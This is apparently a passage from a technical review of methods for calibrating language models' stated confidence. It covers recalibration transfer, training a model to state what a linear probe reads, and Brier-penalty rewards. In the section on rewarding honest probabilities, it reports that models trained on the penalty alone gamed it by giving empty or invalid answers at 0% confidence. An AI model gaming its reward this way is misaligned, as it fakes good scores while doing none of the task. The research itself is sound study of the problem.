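How often answers at a given stated confidence are correct also depends on the base rate, the share of all questions the model answers correctly. Model A stated 95% for 60 of its 80 right answers and 40 of its 120 wrong ones. Suppose it does so at the same rates on harder questions, of which it answers only 10% correctly. By Bayes' rule, its "95%" answers are now correct 20% of the time instead of 60%, and its "80%" answers 4% of the time instead of 20%. A user who knows the new base rate can adjust for this without checking individual answers, but only if the model's hit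 and false alarm rates have stayed the same.

The relationship between report and success also needs to keep the same sign and slope. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives an example in which a model states 25% and 75% equally often, and both figures are correct on the old task. On a new task, the model succeeds 75% of the time when it states 25%, and 25% of the time when it states 75%. Every report is now wrong by 50 points, but the model is still right half the time and gives each report as often as before, so the user could detect the change only by checking some answers from the new task. Isotonic regression on those answers would merge both reports into 50%, whereas a lookup table could recover the reversed relationship.

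### Tests on new tasks

Afrin and Shihab also tested how well mappings carry over from one task to another in practice. They had eight small language models judge another model's answers in eight areas, including arithmetic, programming and summarising, and state the probability that each answer was correct. Although these probabilities are not self-reports, they can be recalibrated in the same way. They fitted each mapping to 24 answers from one task and then applied it to another, testing 448 combinations of judge, original task and new task.

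| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Share of cases made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling from the old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling from the old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression from the old task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt scaling, adjusted for an estimated new base rate | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling from 16 answers on the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Platt scaling, which did best within a dataset in *Wired for Overconfidence*, was among the less reliable methods here. The base-rate adjustment worked when Afrin and Shihab simulated a change in the base rate alone, so its failure on real tasks suggests that more than the base rate had changed. The adjustment also had to estimate the new base rate from only 16 unlabelled reports.

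The best correction in the table lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to about 0.243, which is hardly better than the 0.25 for always reporting 50%. Temperature scaling probably did well mainly because it pulls overconfident reports towards 50%. Correction could do more harm to judges whose original reports were better. Platt scaling fitted on an old task raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's Brier score by 0.052 on average, whereas Platt scaling fitted on 16 answers from the new task lowered it by the same amount.

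A mapping learned on some tasks can also make decisions worse when applied to another. When users accepted every answer that the judges rated at least 50% likely to be correct, Platt scaling learned from the other tasks cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average decision loss from 0.507 to 0.728.

Results for self-reports are similar. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted isotonic regression to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA, where the model answered 73% of questions correctly. The ECE was 0.013 on new TriviaQA questions, but 0.274 on three other sets of factual questions, where the model's accuracy averaged 26%. On those three sets, the mapping still halved the average Brier score, from 0.468 to 0.236, but a model that always stated its success rate on each set would have scored about 0.174.

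*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports better results. Platt mappings fitted on any one of three datasets improved calibration on the other two, sometimes by more than a mapping fitted on the target dataset itself. Its explanation is that a mapping transfers when the model errs in the same direction on both datasets. Transfer may therefore work between two tasks on which a model is overconfident, but fail when the new task is easy.

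### Training a model to state what a probe reads

Recalibration can't add information to a report, but training can change what the report is based on. Xi and colleagues first compared Qwen3-14B's stated confidence with the output of a linear probe they had trained on TriviaQA to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The probe used the model's activations after it had finished reasoning and just before it answered.

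| Question set | Calibration error, stated | Resolution, stated | Calibration error, probe | Resolution, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.001 | 0.116 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.098 |
| NQ-open | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.077 |
| SimpleQA | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.004 |

The probe did better than stated confidence on both measures for every set. On the first three sets, its resolution was about two to three times as high, so even perfectly recalibrating the stated confidence could not have made it match the probe. On SimpleQA, where the model answered only about 7% of questions correctly, neither source had much resolution.

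Most users of a model cannot see its activations, so Xi and colleagues trained the model to state the probe's estimate itself:

1. They sampled 20 responses to each TriviaQA training question, each with reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.
2. They replaced the stated confidence with the probe's estimate, including where it appeared in the reasoning.
3. Another model rejected responses whose wording no longer fitted the number, such as "definitely true" next to 35.
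4. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

In one response, the model named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture and stated 85% confidence. The correct answer is Glasgow. The researchers kept the wrong answer but changed the stated confidence to 66%.

After this training, ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from an average of 0.542 to 0.113 on the other sets. Fine-tuning the model on the same kind of responses without replacing the confidence still left ECE at 0.522 on the other sets, so the new confidence figures must account for most of the improvement.

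Xi and colleagues do not split the trained model's Brier score into its components, but their results give a lower bound on resolution. Calibration error is at least ECE², because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. Resolution is therefore at least uncertainty − Brier score + ECE², apart from small terms left over by binning.

| Question set | Brier score before | Brier score after | Resolution before | Resolution after, at least |
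|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.097 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.455 | 0.130 | 0.040 | 0.084 |
| NQ-open | 0.416 | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.061 |
| SimpleQA | 0.532 | 0.105 | 0.001 | unclear |

On TriviaQA, slightly more than half of the improvement came from better calibration and most of the rest from better resolution. On the other three sets, more than four fifths of the improvement came from better calibration, assuming the trained model's resolution was no higher than the probe's. The final Brier score on SimpleQA is still worse than the 0.070 the model would get by always stating its success rate of 7.6% as its confidence.

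More accurate training figures did not produce better self-reports. Xi and colleagues also trained a model to state how often its sampled answers to a question had been right. With ten samples, this figure was typically off from the true success rate by 8 percentage points, compared with 19 for the average probe estimate. But ECE on the other sets was 0.227, twice as high as with the probe. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to state what its activations already represent, but has to memorise the remaining differences between training questions, which does not help with new ones. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

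The new confidence is also more informative about the question than about the particular answer. When the original model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked a right one above a wrong one only 65% of the time. The training doesn't expose firm misconceptions either. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, the trained model stated an average confidence of 69% when it kept choosing the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options.

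On the mathematics test MATH-500, training improved only how well confidence separated right from wrong answers. AUROC rose from 0.638 to 0.872, but ECE went from 0.045 to 0.053. The original model usually stated very high confidence, which happened to be nearly correct because 94% of its answers with a readable confidence were right.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward gives a model no reason to state low confidence when it guesses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty:

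reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated probability. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

A model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating q = p. Without the initial c, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p) − (q − p)², and a model could reach the maximum of zero by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating 0%. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence and got a perfect Brier score without answering any question correctly.

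Not every proper score can replace the Brier penalty. With a logarithmic penalty (using natural logarithms), an honest answer with a 25% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.31, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence does better. A model trained with this penalty on a small guessing task always gave an invalid answer. The same penalty did not cause this on HotpotQA, a set of questions about several passages of text.

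The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with either the ordinary reward or the reward with the Brier penalty. In each pair of figures below, the one for the ordinary reward comes first.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0%, 62.1% | 0.37, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.69 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2%, 60.8% | 0.38, 0.06 | 0.50, 0.73 |
| MATH-500 | 38.6%, 45.4% | 0.61, 0.19 | 0.50, 0.72 |
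| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.5%, 41.5% | 0.60, 0.16 | 0.50, 0.55 |
| SimpleQA | 12.4%, 12.1% | 0.88, 0.34 | 0.50, 0.60 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 80.1%, 86.3% | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8%, 91.3% | 0.09, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.73 |

On HotpotQA, the Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21. The model trained with the ordinary reward stated nearly 100% confidence in everything, so its resolution was about zero and its calibration error was about 0.37² = 0.14. The other model had a resolution of roughly 0.026 and almost no calibration error. So about five sixths of the improvement came from better calibration.

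The calibration gain disappeared on the two sets that the models found easiest. On CommonsenseQA, the models were right about 91% of the time, so near-certainty was almost correct, and the model trained with the Brier penalty was mostly too cautious. Its reports were nevertheless more informative. When Damani and colleagues trained the models on mathematics instead, the penalty similarly raised ECE on GSM8K from 0.05 to 0.12.

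On GPQA, by contrast, resolution hardly improved. The AUROC was 0.55, with a margin of error of 0.05, and always stating the model's success rate would have given a better Brier score (0.24 instead of 0.27). On SimpleQA, doing so would have given 0.11 instead of 0.24.

*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps Damani and colleagues' reward and also uses the confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with a similar reward, but its average stated confidence was still above 90% after 437 training steps. They had done little tuning, so this is weak evidence against the method.

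They also tested ConfTuner, which fine-tunes a model's final confidence figure with a Brier penalty. On the three other sets, ConfTuner had a higher average AUROC than their method (0.815 compared with 0.783) and a similar ECE (0.125 compared with 0.113). But when the model also stated a confidence in its reasoning, the final figure differed from it by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for their method. A user who reads the reasoning would then see two conflicting reports and need to know which one the training had corrected.

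Another option is to leave the model's own report unchanged and train a separate model to estimate its confidence, as *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) does. When the separate model was trained at one stage of the main model's training and used at another, its AUROC stayed between 0.869 and 0.893 and its ECE between 0.092 and 0.119. It transferred less consistently to models in the later stages of training with Damani and colleagues' reward. A developer who continues to train a model would therefore need to recheck an old correction, just as they would need to remeasure the model's behaviour before relying on its self-predictions.
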